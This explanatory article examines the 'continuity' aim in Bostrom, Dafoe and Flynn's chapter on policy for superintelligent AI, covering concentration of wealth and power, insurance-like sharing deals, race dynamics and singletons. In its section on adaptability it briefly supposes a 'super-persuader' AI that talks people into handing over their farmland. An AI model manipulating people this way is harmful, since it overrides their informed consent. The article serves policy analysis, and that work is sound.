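# Continuity as an aim in the transition to superintelligent AI: the proposal of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn

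## The 2020 chapter and its method

Continuity is one of twelve qualities that Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn want public policy to have if superintelligent AI is on its way. A policy with this quality would keep enough order and institutional stability for people to make agreements and rely on them, and would not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made the proposal in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on the ethics of AI. They call each quality a desideratum, meaning a reason for pushing policy in some direction, to be weighed against other considerations. They define superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability and can drive revolutionary technological and economic change far faster than such change happens now.

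### The authors and the versions

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn all worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed it from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already made him the best-known writer on the subject. Dafoe came from Yale, where he studied peace between great powers. He became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile, *Allan Dafoe*. Flynn, a lawyer, was the centre's founding assistant director and later a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's profile, *Carrick Flynn*.

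Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first circulated the text in 2016 as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. A 2018 revision, marked version 4.3, has the present title, and a footnote gives another earlier title, "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI". In October 2020 the bioethicist S. Matthew Liao published the chapter in his edited volume *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where it opens the part on the long-term impact of superintelligence. Bostrom's own list of publications still uses the 2016 title.

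*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* compares the 2016 and 2018 texts and lists three main changes. The 2018 text has a rewritten opening. It uses the phrase "vector field approach" in its title and body, while the 2016 text only alluded to the idea. It also renames the last group of desiderata from "Mode" to "Process" and splits one item, "Responsibility and wisdom", into three. The notes don't compare the versions section by section, so other passages may also have changed.

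The two abstracts differ in tone. In 2016, Bostrom and colleagues began by saying that machine superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century. In 2018, they called it a "speculative prospect" and the policy setting "hypothetical". They still used "desideratum" to mean a consideration that deserves more weight in long-term AI policy than it gets in other kinds of policy.

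### What the authors assume

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a scenario in which engineers develop cheap machines with general intelligence that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention. The one exception is work that customers want because a person did it, such as making goods by hand. Early superintelligent systems may then quickly build better ones, a feedback process called an intelligence explosion. Progress in AI speeds up progress in medicine, energy, transport and much else, and economic growth rates rise, plausibly by several orders of magnitude.

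An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim is a large one. A footnote gives some sense of scale. Over the past century, world output per person doubled about every 35 years. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn draw on the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that doublings could come every year or even every month once machines reach human-level intelligence in the form of emulated brains. Most institutions that people rely on, from pension funds to treaties, developed while the world changed at the slower pace.

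Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume for the sake of analysis that superintelligence will arrive this century, but they do not argue that it will. They mention surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but their analysis does not depend on those figures. They invite anyone who finds the assumption mistaken to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

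In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay on Liao's volume, the philosopher John Symons judged that parts of the 2020 chapter arguably depend on unrealistically optimistic predictions about how soon superintelligence will come. He still valued the chapter as a "philosophical fable", useful in the way the state of nature was useful to early modern political philosophers, who imagined life without government to work out what government is for. He pointed out that ordinary economic growth also changes what rich countries owe to poor ones, and that societies have to deal with population, allocation and the pace of change whether or not the singularity arrives.

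Doubt that superintelligence will arrive does not undermine the reasoning, since Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue only about what would follow if it did. Symons's remark that these problems exist anyway is more interesting, because the chapter's method depends on a contrast between special circumstances and familiar ones. The authors could accept the remark, since they hold that some familiar problems would become more extreme in a transition to superintelligence. Their argument requires only that the difference be large enough to change what a sensible government should do.

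### The vector field approach

People disagree about what policy is for, and a list of recommendations for the whole world has to deal with that. Bostrom and colleagues do so by asking how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policies that people already favour, whatever those are. They neither defend a single moral or political standard against its rivals nor assume one or more standards without defending them and work out what follows from each.

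The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here each point stands for a normative position, such as a view about how much governments should do to reduce inequality. The arrow at that point shows which way someone who holds the position should move once the circumstances change. The authors use the term metaphorically and calculate nothing, but they do write the idea down as a scheme:

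- *X* is the emphasis that a person thinks states should give to some objective under present circumstances.
- *Y* is a set of special circumstances that would hold in a transition to superintelligence.
- *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) is the emphasis that the same person should want states to give to the objective in those circumstances.

The function *f* should be fairly simple and defined over the whole range of positions, so that everyone can put in their own *X* and get a result.

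Their example is economic equality. Some ideologies treat it as a central aim of public policy, while others think that states should do little to pursue it beyond relieving the worst poverty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social democrat gives equality an emphasis of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a classical liberal gives it 2. In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount, say 1, so the social democrat should go to 8 and the liberal to 3. They still disagree as much as before, and neither has given up a principle. *X* measures how hard the state should pursue equality in given conditions, not how much equality ultimately matters, so it can change without any change in a person's values.

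The function may also be more complicated. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that people might have to think of equality differently in a world with superintelligent AI, because some dimensions of inequality could stop mattering while others grew more important. A single number would not capture that change. To give an example that is not in the chapter, someone might care less about gaps in income once everybody is rich and more about gaps in control over powerful AI systems. The recommendation would then be to move emphasis from one kind of equality to another.

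A later passage, about meat, gives *f* yet another shape. A planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and a little about animals may permit factory farming while the country is poor, because it makes meat cheap. As the country grows richer, the cost of protecting animals matters less, and at some point the planner starts to restrict the practice. With enough wealth, a planner who cares slightly about animals and one who cares a great deal end up with much the same policy, but a planner who does not care at all never restricts it. Abundance would therefore raise every emphasis above zero to a similar level but leave an emphasis of zero unchanged, whereas adding a fixed amount would raise that one too.

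### When the method fails

This method requires a pattern in how superintelligence affects different ideologies. If its implications for each ideology were unrelated, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn concede, *f* would be only a lookup table with a separate entry for every position. The social democrat's entry might read "much more", the liberal's "slightly less" and the religious conservative's "the question no longer arises", and nobody could infer one entry from the others. No general statement beginning "however much emphasis you now give to equality" would be true. Analysts would again have to defend one standard or examine many of them one at a time.

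*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* calls it funny that this condition had to be spelled out, and takes it to mean simply that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the condition is stronger and requires facts to matter in a *shared* way. If one person thinks mostly about material consumption and another mostly about dignity and relationships, the same fact may move both of them, but in largely unrelated ways. The commenter is right, because facts could matter enormously to every ideology and *f* could still be a lookup table.

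Bostrom and colleagues must therefore show a common direction for each desideratum separately, and they claim only "some interesting patterns" that hold for many widely shared preferences. They recommend continuity to the extent that a person dislikes large shifts in wealth and power, so the recommendation does not apply to anyone who would welcome such a shift.

A pattern is not sufficient either, because Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn admit a desideratum only if it remains desirable as general advice. They call this requirement a basic universalizability criterion. In a footnote, they imagine that the special circumstances give actor A a stronger reason than usual to harm actor B, and give B a stronger reason than usual to harm A. An analyst could turn this pattern into advice for everybody, "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". Each actor might like to attack, but neither would want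 everybody to follow that advice.

This case could plausibly arise. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe developers who abandon caution in a race to reach superintelligence first, and rivals in such a race could well have growing reasons to sabotage one another. Without the criterion, the method would turn each side's private reason for sabotage into a public policy recommendation.

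Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn aim to be "somewhat neutral" between commonly held moral views, ideologies and the private interests of influential actors, and they consider prudence and political feasibility alongside ethics. This makes their results useful to governments and companies, which do not act on ethics alone. It also limits the neutrality, because the interests of people with little influence count largely to the extent that more influential people value them. For example, the argument that a girl in an Azerbaijani village should share in the gains from a technology that puts her at risk is addressed to actors whose standards include fairness.

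### The twelve desiderata

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn derive one or more desiderata from each special circumstance and sort them under four headings. Efficiency concerns the total amount of benefit, and allocation concerns how it is divided. Population concerns the creation of new beings, especially digital minds that may have moral status. Process concerns how people make the decisions.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it asks for |
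|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence comes eventually, and its benefits reach people soon. |
| | AI safety | Developers can make superintelligent AI behave as intended without excessive cost, and they proceed with care. |
| | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination, someone takes them in time. |
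| | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly and adapt, so that chaos and conflict waste little. |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone whom the transition puts at risk gets a share of the gains. |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity | Values that few people oppose, and that a tiny part of total resources could satisfy, receive that part. |
| | **Continuity** | Order and institutions hold, and wealth and power do not concentrate or reshuffle more than necessary. |
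| Population | Mind crime prevention | Sentient digital minds suffer as little mistreatment as possible. |
| | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new beings, to avoid mass poverty and political erosion. |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Those in charge can rethink basic assumptions, judge well and understand the technology. |
| | Speed and decisiveness | Leaders can decide and act worldwide at short notice, or can slow AI development down. |
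| | Adaptability | Laws, norms and principles can change to fit new conditions. |

Bostrom and colleagues thus place continuity under allocation, although half of its content resembles non-turbulence, which they place under efficiency. The same upheaval can destroy value, as when governments rush through bad regulation, and change who owns and controls what remains. They treat the loss of value under efficiency and the change in ownership and control under allocation.

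Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say they do not expect to settle old quarrels about distribution in a few pages. With the vector field approach, they avoid those quarrels by considering only what superintelligence would add to them. According to the reader's notes, it follows that the sections on efficiency and population depend on technical details of AI, whereas those on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, industrial or agricultural. If so, the case for continuity requires only change that is fast and large enough to upset existing holdings of wealth and power, which a slower or less complete replacement of human labour might also produce.

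Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think a good proposal would satisfy every desideratum to a high degree. They do not rank the twelve or say how much of one a government should give up for another, so the arrows in their vector field have a direction but usually no length. They also do not claim that the list is complete.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also offer no concrete policy. They leave the search for proposals that meet the desiderata to further research, and they expect the answers to differ between actors, since a small state, a large state and an AI company have different powers and political constraints. They use "policy proposal" broadly, to include plans that private companies, research funders and non-profit organisations make for themselves.

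## What continuity asks for and why

### The two clauses

Bostrom and colleagues define continuity in two clauses. Clause (i) requires an orderly path to superintelligence, with institutions stable enough for actors "to benefit from opportunities for trade" while nobody yet knows who will win or lose. They mention social safety nets here, presumably because these are a form of insurance, which people have to take out before they know whether they will need it. Clause (ii) requires the path to "prevent concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large". Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed, and permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence.

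Bostrom and colleagues ask only for a "reasonable degree" of continuity. They object to unnecessarily large shifts, which accepts that some large shifts may be necessary. They do not explain how much continuity is reasonable or what would make a large shift necessary.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also do not say that existing laws, property rights and decision procedures must stay in force. Readers may infer this from clause (i), because agreements depend on courts, registries and governments, and anyone who wants reliable agreements will be inclined to keep the institutions that uphold them now. But a new treaty organisation could satisfy the clause if people could count on it, and a court that could not keep up with events could fail to satisfy it, however long established.

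Continuity also differs from non-turbulence, which concerns efficiency losses from chaos and conflict. A government that rushed through a bad law making everyone 10 per cent poorer would violate non-turbulence but leave the distribution of wealth unchanged. If one company calmly and legally bought most of the world's farmland, ownership would become highly concentrated, though there might be no chaos or waste.

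### Concentration and permutation

Concentration is most extreme when one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. Permutation is most extreme when an actor's present rank does not help predict its future rank, or when the ranking is even reversed. Either can happen without the other, as can be seen by imagining four people who own 100 units between them.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Gini coefficient |
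|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Concentration without permutation | 85 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.645 |
| Permutation without concentration | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 0.375 |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and rises towards 1 as one member of a large population comes to own everything. It rises steeply in the second row, although all four people keep the same wealth ranking. It does not change in the third row, because the four fortunes are the same and only their owners differ.

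Economists who study income mobility make a similar distinction. Jäntti and Jenkins (2013), in *Income Mobility*, separate exchange mobility, in which people swap positions, from structural mobility, which comes from changes in the shape of the distribution. They do this by comparing ranks instead of incomes. Their two reference points for exchange mobility match the limiting cases of permutation. One is "origin independence", where people's starting points have no bearing on where they end up, and the other is "rank reversal".

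### Why extreme shifts become more likely

Bostrom and colleagues claim that extreme forms of both concentration and permutation are more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than outside one, but they do not predict that either will happen. They admit that they cannot fully justify the comparison, and they offer four possible causes as illustrations.

Three of these would mainly concentrate wealth and power. Income from capital is less equal than income from wages, so inequality rises if machines replace most workers and a larger share of income goes to owners of capital. The first developer to reach superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which could let that developer determine the whole future alone. Automated security and surveillance could also mean that a regime no longer needs support from the public or wider elites, so its members could keep more of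 the national output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators currently rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert them.

The remaining cause is churn, which would mainly produce permutation. When technology changes quickly and unpredictably, some people and firms are well placed or make lucky bets, while others see their skills, investments and business models lose value. This reshuffling might happen only once. Bostrom and colleagues think the growing importance of capital could reduce permutation after the transition, because capital is easier to leave to one's children than talent is, and with life extension the owners could keep it themselves.

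An investor would normally guard against churn by owning a little of everything. Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why this may not work:

- Some assets are not for sale or are expensive to find, such as shares in secretive start-ups, private companies and some national economies.
- A firm or a country may depend so heavily on one industry that it cannot hedge or change direction quickly.
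- By the time investors notice a new class of asset, much of its growth may be over.
- Other people will gamble, and one of them may win enough to overtake even a perfectly diversified fortune.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add that large-scale violations of contracts and property rights would make hedging even harder, and that states may find it as hard to protect their military power by diversifying as investors find it to protect their wealth. The point about gamblers is weaker than the others, because a lucky gambler can overtake a diversified investor without the investor losing any money. It matters only to those who care about their relative position, as states competing for military power do.

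### The argument from reshuffling

From here Bostrom and colleagues reach continuity in three short steps:

1. Extreme concentration and permutation are more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in familiar circumstances.
2. Many actors disvalue such shifts, because they hold a moral view that condemns them, such as some versions of social contract theory, or simply because they expect to lose.
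3. Those actors should therefore regard continuity as a desideratum.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that policy can make the shifts smaller at an acceptable cost.

Some people expect to gain, however, and Bostrom and colleagues consider them in a footnote that distinguishes two kinds of permutation. One kind resembles an ordinary lottery, in which people with more tickets can expect to win more. If the four people above staked everything in such a lottery, Ana would have a 50 per cent chance of winning all 100 units and Dan a 5 per cent chance. On average, each would end up with what they already had, so anyone who dislikes risk would rather not play.

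The other kind is random role-switching. Each person draws one of the four names from an urn and takes over that person's holdings. All four can expect 25 units on average, which is less than Ana or Ben has but more than Carla or Dan has. Economists often represent dislike of risk with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, the draw is worth as much as a certain 18 units, so Carla, with 15, and Dan, with 5, should still want to play.

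Bostrom and colleagues concede that, leaving aside the costs of social disruption, role-switching would on average benefit the poor at the expense of incumbent elites. But they argue that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality, not merely for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich.

Experiments give this reply some support. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (2017), Xie, Ho and colleagues asked people to accept or reject transfers of money between two others. Adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the two recipients' ranks, even though rejecting it sometimes left more inequality in place. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found a general dislike of rank reversals. But participants in the online study *Rank reversal aversion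 and fairness in hierarchies* were more willing to reverse ranks when they thought the hierarchy was unfair.

The participants in Xie and colleagues' game had nothing at stake, whereas everyone does in a transition to superintelligence. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution*, gave 55 people a version of the game in which a transfer between two others could move the participant up or down the ranking without changing their earnings. Participants showed a dislike of reversing the others' ranks only when their own rank stayed the same. They rejected about 35 per cent of offers that lowered their own rank and 17 per cent of those that raised it. Small games among strangers provide little direct evidence about nations, but these suggest that people's unselfish dislike of permutation gives way when their own positions are at stake.

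There is also an unselfish case for some permutation. Jäntti and Jenkins report wide support for the idea that people's prospects should not depend on their origins, because such independence seems to indicate equality of opportunity. That ideal mostly concerns parents and children, whereas a fast transition to superintelligence would change the relative positions of living adults. It has less force among adults, whose incomes partly reflect their own ability and effort. Still, someone who thinks that present fortunes rest on inherited privilege could reasonably see a weaker link with the past as an improvement.

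The vector field approach is therefore not as neutral as Bostrom and colleagues want it to be. A poor person with little to lose, or a revolutionary, could accept every factual claim they make and draw the opposite conclusion. Their argument against concentration is stronger. In the table, three of the four people lose when wealth concentrates, while only two lose when the order reverses, and at the limit of concentration everyone loses except one person.

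Even here it matters what people lose. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of output would give everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75. If total wealth also grew 50-fold, Dan's share could fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and he would still own ten times as much. People who care mainly about comfort might not mind that kind of concentration, but those who care about power would, because power over other people does not grow with the economy.

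### The argument from the veil of ignorance

Bostrom and colleagues have another argument, which can persuade even people who hope to win. It begins with the "veil of ignorance", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also treats the veil as hypothetical when applying it to AI, and considers principles as demanding as a requirement that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. But Bostrom and colleagues use the phrase for a real uncertainty, since nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it.

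The more wealth most actors have, the less they gain from each additional unit, so they are averse to risk. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of having power over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of power over none. Such actors would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains from superintelligence and leaves individuals in control of their own lives.

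Suppose two parties have even chances of reaching superintelligence first. The winner will own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and the loser 1 per cent, unless they agree beforehand to an 80–20 split. Each party's expected share is 50 per cent either way, so a party indifferent to risk would have no reason to sign. A party with logarithmic utility would value a gamble at even odds as much as a certain amount equal to the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together.

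| Arrangement | Outcomes | Worth as much as a certain |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 99 or 1 | √(99 × 1) ≈ 10 |
| Deal with certain enforcement | 80 or 20 | √(80 × 20) = 40 |
| Deal with a 50 per cent chance of enforcement | 80 or 20; otherwise 99 or 1 | √(10 × 40) = 20 |

The deal makes each party's prospects worth four times as much. Doubt about enforcement removes two thirds of the gain, because the loser might still end up with 1 per cent. If anything, logarithmic utility understates the benefit. It corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people usually score higher and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the three arrangements are worth about 4, 36 and 9.

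With logarithmic utility, even a party that is 93 per cent sure of winning could prefer the enforced deal. But on this argument, a likely winner has no reason to share with people who have no chance of winning and nothing else to offer. Their claim to a share has to rest on fairness, which Bostrom and colleagues cover under universal benefit.

Timing and enforcement matter because a party's interests change once it wins. It can then keep 99 per cent by breaking its promise or 80 per cent by honouring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China. Both might now prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, but once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. Rawls's imaginary parties do not have this problem, since nobody has to make them keep their agreement.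 Real parties need institutions that last after the veil of ignorance lifts, and this is how the argument supports clause (i).

Those institutions would have to do more than detect cheating. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), agreements that rely on verification alone become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules before others could respond.

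### Continuity and conflict

Bostrom and colleagues mention conflict as a source of waste but do not claim that continuity would prevent war. That claim is a fairly natural inference from the veil-of-ignorance argument. Suppose either party in the example could start a war that destroyed most of the world's wealth and left each side with a guaranteed 15 per cent of the original total. Fighting would be better than no deal, which is worth 10 per cent, but worse than a deal with even a 50 per cent chance of enforcement, which is worth 20 per cent.

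The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states can go to war because they cannot make binding promises to each other. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this to superintelligence and sees a significant risk that a state would attack a rival to stop it from developing the technology first. Nuclear weapons raised a similar fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

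*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that history would repeat itself: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. If war is less likely for these reasons, a sharing agreement would do less to reduce the risk of it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its adversaries. Adversaries who felt sure that the United States would win and abuse its victory would be hard to convince. The promise could work much better on adversaries who were only worried, by keeping their fear below the point at which they would start a war.

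Sharing may also reduce the pressure to deploy dangerous systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it, so each rival's choice between leading and following depends on the difference between winning and losing, not on the size of the catastrophe. For some values of the model's parameters, both rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calculates that giving the loser a large enough share of the prize eliminates these cases. The result assumes that the loser would otherwise get almost nothing, and the 99-to-1 example is so stark for the same reason.

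### Rules or shares

Continuity in a transition can mean that existing laws, property rights and decision procedures stay in force (continuity of rules), or that the distribution of wealth and power stays close to what it was (continuity of shares). In quiet times the two usually go together, but with superintelligence one could hold without the other.

Suppose that the founder of an AI company, who once held a tiny share of the world's wealth, comes to own a fifth of it without breaking any law or contract. The legal rules have stayed in place while the distribution of wealth has changed greatly. A legislature could restore the old distribution with a new windfall tax that takes most of her gains and returns them to everyone else in proportion to what they had before, but this would override property rights on which she had relied.

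The veil-of-ignorance argument favours reliable rules, but they need not be old ones. If the legislature passed the windfall tax years in advance, while nobody knew who the founder would be, the tax would be the kind of insurance that clause (i) is meant to protect. The argument from reshuffling is about shares of wealth and power. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* interprets continuity in this sense, as a wish to sustain the existing "concentration and distribution of wealth and power".

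That reading is stricter than clause (ii), which Bostrom and colleagues direct against greater inequality and against reordering. If a government changed the four people's shares from 50, 30, 15 and 5 to 35, 28, 21 and 16, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.375 to 0.16 and everyone would keep the same rank. The shares would change a good deal, but they would not become more concentrated, and they would not be permuted if permutation is measured by rank.

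## Where continuity conflicts with the chapter's other aims

Bostrom and colleagues do not rank their desiderata or discuss how continuity might conflict with the others, but comparing the definitions reveals several conflicts. The sharpest is with conditional stabilization, which may require someone to hold the kind of power that continuity opposes.

### Emergency power

Bostrom and colleagues think that if superintelligent AI led to the discovery of a cheap, easily built doomsday device, containing it could require extreme and novel forms of global surveillance and restraint. They want someone to be able to impose these in time, perhaps by establishing a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. They suggest preferring paths of development that give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, for use if the world needs stabilizing. But such an advantage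 is also one of their four possible causes of extreme shifts in wealth and power.

As worded, conditional stabilization and continuity are compatible. Conditional stabilization calls for drastic measures only *if* a catastrophe would otherwise follow, and continuity counts against only *unnecessarily* large concentration. Continuity therefore permits a singleton if nothing less would save everyone, but it favours joint monitoring of a few laboratories by several states if that would be enough to contain the device.

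But the "if" applies only to using emergency power, which has to exist before any emergency. An actor that could take over the world whenever it chose would already have enormous influence over everyone else, even if the emergency never came. Some power is therefore concentrated before anyone knows whether that will be necessary.

Bostrom and colleagues do not say who would judge the necessity. If the powerful actor decides, it has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. If others decide, they must be able to stop it from acting without their permission, in which case its advantage is not really decisive. A wrong decision could also be very hard to undo. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) points out that when an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and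 with good enough surveillance it might last forever. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about a related argument of Bostrom's rather than continuity, concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall.

A singleton need not be a dictatorship, however. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one, and it could contain many independent people and groups pursuing their own aims. Wealth and votes could therefore be widely spread even with a single agency at the top. Bostrom adds that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive technological lead could share benefits more fairly than one created by whoever had won it. This is close to the veil-of-ignorance argument applied to world government.

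Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a similar position in its essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). If one project is to lead, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with power balanced between them, a fully global project, or a single country with power distributed inside it and strong protections against a takeover. Several members would then have to agree that an emergency was real. That is a reasonable answer to who should judge, but each additional veto slows the response.

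### Fast decisions and new rules

Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly, and to impose global arrangements much faster than states now negotiate and ratify treaties. This conflicts with continuity and might alarm anyone who has signed a long-term agreement, because a constitution that a government can rewrite quickly offers little security.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn allow for the alternative of slowing AI development until slower procedures can keep up. That suits continuity much better, if it is possible. Forethought finds some hope for it in the interests of current leaders. Those in the United States and China would probably not want to gamble on a new world order, and an economy that doubled every six months would destabilise both countries. But each might gain by racing ahead while the other held back. One country could also build a large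 enough lead to pause without being overtaken, though this would concentrate power further.

Adaptability, the aim that laws and norms can change to fit new conditions, seems to conflict with continuity more directly. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A company with such a system could buy most of the world's farmland from willing owners. Ownership would then be extraordinarily concentrated, even though contract law had not changed.

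Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent to a transaction might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also propose holding back extremely persuasive systems until better defences exist. In this case continuity of rules conflicts with continuity of shares, because the old distribution survives only if the law changes.

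Other rules would have different effects if they were left unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues mention the life sentence. A court that imposes one on a 30-year-old today expects it to last perhaps 50 years. If AI-enabled medicine let the prisoner live for 1,000 years, the same sentence would last about twenty times as long. They also mention freedom of thought, which is harmless in humans but could permit abuse by an AI, because an AI that imagined a suffering person in enough detail might create a mind that really suffered.

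Continuity conflicts less with the other aims if it protects the procedures for changing rules more than the rules themselves. A legislature could redefine valid consent after public debate, and courts could decide what happens to earlier contracts. People would still know who makes the law and how to challenge it. This would be enough for much of the trade and insurance that clause (i) protects, but a promise to share the gains from AI would need stronger protection against a later majority.

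This solution is limited because fast constitutional change may also alter the amendment process, and people cannot rely on a process that could suddenly change. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critique of Bostrom and Shulman's list, argues that there is a deeper difficulty, which is that talk of "adapting" rights understates how far the concepts would have to change. It imagines a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters online, where they keep posting after the election. If these systems have moral status, silencing one might be worse for it than silencing a person, perhaps more like depriving a person of air. Free speech law was not designed for such a case. If the critique is right, legislators could follow every established procedure and still be amending the wrong concepts.

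Adaptability could also lead to concentration of power. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether a superintelligent AI could learn what people want without their having to vote. A government might use this reasoning to justify ending elections, though they do not advocate that. Voting also lets people remove rulers who stop caring what the public wants, and an accurate model of people's preferences would not give them that power.

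### When the transition ends and the hierarchy stays

Bostrom and colleagues want continuity on the path to superintelligence, but they do not ask that present hierarchies last afterwards. Yet hierarchies that survive the transition could become very hard to change. They suggest that this could happen if capital proves easier to preserve than skill. A strong state might also try to bargain for an arrangement that "locks in existing power hierarchies". They doubt that such a bargain would reliably protect the state from upheaval, but if it did, the result would look a lot like continuity.

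Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how an arrangement could last. In the past, rulers died, they could not fully control what the next generation believed, and new technology upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove all three obstacles. A dominant power could train an AI system to uphold a constitution and give it control of the police and army. The power would store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Rival states could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Even without AI enforcement, whoever held a resource at the start could keep it indefinitely if defence became far easier than attack.

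Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. Ten such terms, each twice as long as the last, would cover 10,230 years. A government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each term would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

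This is a serious worry for anyone who starts with little. Dan, who owned 5 of the 100 units in the earlier example, might accept his position more easily if his grandchildren had some chance of a better one. The worry is a reason to correct serious injustices before the transition and to avoid making every arrangement permanent. It is not an argument for a disorderly transition, since the same technology could just as well preserve whatever distribution emerged from the disorder, quite possibly a more concentrated one.

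Forethought therefore proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for all laws, with a limit of 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Their interim status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later.

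Expiry dates conflict with insurance, though. If the two rivals in the earlier example agreed to an 80–20 split for five years, the winner could wait for the deal to lapse and then take 99 per cent. Guarantees to the losers would have to outlast the period in which the winner could ignore them. But decisions about who may use distant star systems could expire without defeating their purpose.

Bostrom and Shulman make a similar distinction. They warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, but they also want "ultra-stable peace" and protection against expropriation, because threats to peace and property would come more often if history sped up. If a war or revolution now threatens people's property every 50 years on average, and history starts to run 100 times faster, a person would face one every six months, or 100 in 50 years. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of keeping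 their savings through each one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping them through all 100.

### A share for everyone

Universal benefit requires transfers to compensate people for risk, and epsilon-magnanimity requires them because a rich world could satisfy many modest claims at trivial cost. Clause (ii) of continuity allows transfers that narrow the gap without changing anyone's rank, though a stricter rule that kept every share exactly as it is would forbid any transfer. Even the permitted transfers conflict with the expectations of owners who rely on keeping what the law now lets them keep, and how severe that conflict is depends on growth.

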